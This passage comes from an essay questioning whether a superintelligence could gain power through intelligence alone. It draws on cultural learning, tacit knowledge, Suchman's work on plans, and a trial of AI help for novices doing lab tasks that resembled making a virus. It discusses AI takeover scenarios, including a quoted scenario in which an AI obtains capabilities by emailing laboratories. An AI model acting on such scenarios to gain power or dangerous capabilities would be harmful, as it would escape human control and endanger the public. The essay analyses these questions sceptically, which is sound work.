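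No doctor examined Burke or Wills, so the vitamin deficiency is a later diagnosis, and they were also starving. But they had eaten large amounts of a food that kept the people living nearby healthy, and they couldn't have worked out what was missing by thinking harder.

Safe preparation of cassava, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, is even harder to work out alone. Bitter varieties release cyanide unless the cook prepares them properly. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes an outbreak of konzo, a paralysing disease, among hungry people in Mozambique who couldn't wait for the process to finish. In his book, Henrich points out that partly treated cassava can taste fine and cause no immediate illness, so a cook who skipped a step might never connect it with an illness that came much later. He concludes that groups developed the full procedure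 over generations, through trial, error and imitation, and that no individual invented it.

OpenEvo's *Lost explorers* notes similar deaths in the Arctic. The best-known case is John Franklin's British expedition of 1845, which lost all 129 men in a region where Inuit families lived. Roald Amundsen spent nearly two years in the same area from 1903 with only six companions, and learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel. The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's men, because the land could hardly have fed more than a hundred extra people, however much they knew.

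These stories are good evidence that reasoning is a poor substitute for local knowledge. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail in the same way, since it would presumably have treated the Yantruwanta better than Burke did and asked them how to prepare the nardoo. King survived by going to them for help. A chemist with a modern laboratory could also have found the problem by testing the plant, but would have been relying on the accumulated knowledge of chemistry instead.

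### Toddlers and apes

Henrich's view would be hard to defend if small children already reasoned far better than apes before learning much from their culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school.

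The children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68 percent on tasks about the physical world, such as remembering which cup hid a reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated way to open a tube, the children averaged about 74 percent and the apes only about a third. The researchers concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which let them acquire everything else, and are not simply more intelligent across the board.

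The comparison may have favoured the children, since the testers were human and only the children were dealing with their own species. But the children were far from fully grown, while many of the apes were adolescents or adults. An adult human would easily beat any chimpanzee on the physical tasks. Culture might explain that later gap, but so might brain growth, and the experiment can't separate the two.

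### Why people dominate chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Wood both reason from human power over other animals to the power a superintelligence would have over humans. Their argument works best if people's power comes from individual intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems, for example with the help of tools. Yudkowsky and Wood's argument tends to merge the two. As Narayanan and Kapoor also point out, people's tools and knowledge have improved enormously while their brains have stayed much the same.

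Groups can also lose practical skills while their brains stay the same. Henrich's book describes the Inuit of north-western Greenland, who suffered an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows, and went without them for about forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island taught them again.

Henrich also gives a simple model in which sociable people do better than clever ones. The "Geniuses" each have a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in their lifetime, and the "Butterflies" only 1 in 1,000. But a Genius has one friend to learn from and a Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50 percent chance of learning it. In the long run, the share of people with the invention, x, satisfies

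x = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Lx)^n

where p is the chance of inventing it alone, L the chance of learning it from a friend who has it, and n the number of friends. For the Geniuses, x is 18 percent. For the Butterflies it is 99.9 percent, although they are a hundred times less inventive.

A Butterfly with the invention passes it on to an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 others, so the invention spreads. A Genius passes it on to an average of only 0.5 others, so it keeps dying out. Henrich chose the numbers to make his point, but the model shows why human dominance is weak evidence for the power of a single great mind, since much of the human advantage could come from how well people copy one another.

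One good reply from Yudkowsky's side is that culture needs brains capable of absorbing it. In 1931 the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald and treating them alike. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey spoken commands, but after nine months she had not learned to say any words, while Donald had begun to copy her food calls. She picked up very little human culture from living among people. Henrich agrees that brains matter, and argues that genes and culture shaped each other as humans evolved.

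The other reply is that machines could share knowledge far better than people do. Yudkowsky says in his answer to Chollet that every new human has to start from scratch, whereas a machine can copy and paste. In Henrich's model, machines could be Geniuses with millions of friends and a learning chance of 100 percent. If 50 of them each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of making the invention, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent, and then all of them would have it. But 50 copies of the same program would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so the true figure could be much lower.

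Current AI systems also share less than this suggests. A model normally stays the same while people use it, so other copies don't learn what one copy works out during a task unless someone records it or uses it in training. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive than they seem. If developers solve this problem, Henrich's evidence would then support the view that machines can be powerful, though the power would belong to a society of machines that had built up knowledge over time.

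### What written instructions leave out

Machines can copy only what someone or something has recorded, and much human skill has never been written down. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, called it tacit knowledge and summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean θ, the sharpness of the turn has to be

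1/r = g × tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the turn, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres a second, a lean of 5 degrees calls for a turn with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone stay upright.

The British sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in laboratories. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how scientists learned to build a new kind of gas laser developed by a Canadian laboratory. Reports on the design were available, and the scientists trying to copy it were experienced physicists. Yet nobody built the laser from written sources alone, Collins wrote in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had a working one, and contact with a middleman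 who had never built the laser wasn't enough.

The delay was much longer in a later case, in which Russian physicists measured, around 1980, how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurement until the summer of 1999, and he attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. A *Nature* editorial describes one obstacle. The thread that held the crystal needed a little grease, and the Western scientists tried various lubricants for years before realising that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

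Collins sorted the knowledge that fails to travel between laboratories into five kinds:

- **Concealed:** scientists keep a trick secret, or a journal has no room for it.
- **Mismatched:** the experts don't realise what the newcomers need to know, and the newcomers don't know what to ask.
- **Ostensive:** words can't convey it, but pointing or a demonstration can.
- **Unrecognised:** the experts do something important without noticing, and visitors pick up the habit.
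- **Uncognised:** people do it without any idea how, as when they speak in grammatical sentences.

A superintelligence with good cameras could probably acquire most of this tacit knowledge. It could ask better questions, and it might notice details of technique that experts don't mention, such as a physicist touching his nose. Whether knowledge is tacit also depends on the learner. Engineers have built small robots that keep a bicycle upright by steering, so a steering rule that is useless to human beginners can work well in a program. Language models have also learned grammar from examples.

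But for this the machine has to observe skilled people at work or practise for itself. It can't learn what the reports leave out, however well it reads them. The AI in the scenario that Kelly quoted gets what it needs by emailing laboratories. The physicists Collins studied had detailed reports of a working device, but they failed to build one themselves until they talked to someone who had.

### Plans and photocopiers

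Even complete instructions might not be enough, because whoever carries them out has to adapt them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, argued this in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). In her example, a canoeist about to go down rapids may study the river and plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then turn hard right. Once in the water, the canoeist relies on skill to respond to the current from moment to moment. The plan puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill, but it doesn't control each stroke.

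Suchman tested the idea by filming pairs of people as they used a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had given it a plan for each job, and it was meant to infer which step the users had reached. But it could detect only a few events, such as a button being pressed or a cover being closed, and not the users' conversation or puzzled looks. Sometimes the system registered a wrong action as correct and carried on, so the users discovered the mistake much later. At other times everything was going well, but the users took the next instruction as a sign that they had made an error.

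Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that programs can handle such situations if they keep updating their picture of the world and revising their plans. They were right that nothing in Suchman's study rules this out. The photocopier struggled mainly because it sensed too little, and an AI system with a camera and microphone would do better today. A fast machine could also revise its plan many times in the time a canoeist takes to make one stroke.

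Suchman's point is therefore more an objection to planning from a distance than to intelligent machines. A mind that stays in contact with the work can correct its plan as it goes, while one that sends instructions and waits depends on the judgement of whoever receives them. People in power who act through others likewise rely on workers who know how to fill the gaps in their orders.

### Novices in a laboratory

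*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI advice helps people who have little skill of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

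Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit.

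The result fits the view that laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but it is weak evidence for that view because the novices may also have asked poor questions and the models sometimes gave wrong answers. The models were from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. A trial with novices also does not show how much the same advice would help an experienced technician, who could spot the mistakes and would already have the skills that the instructions left out.
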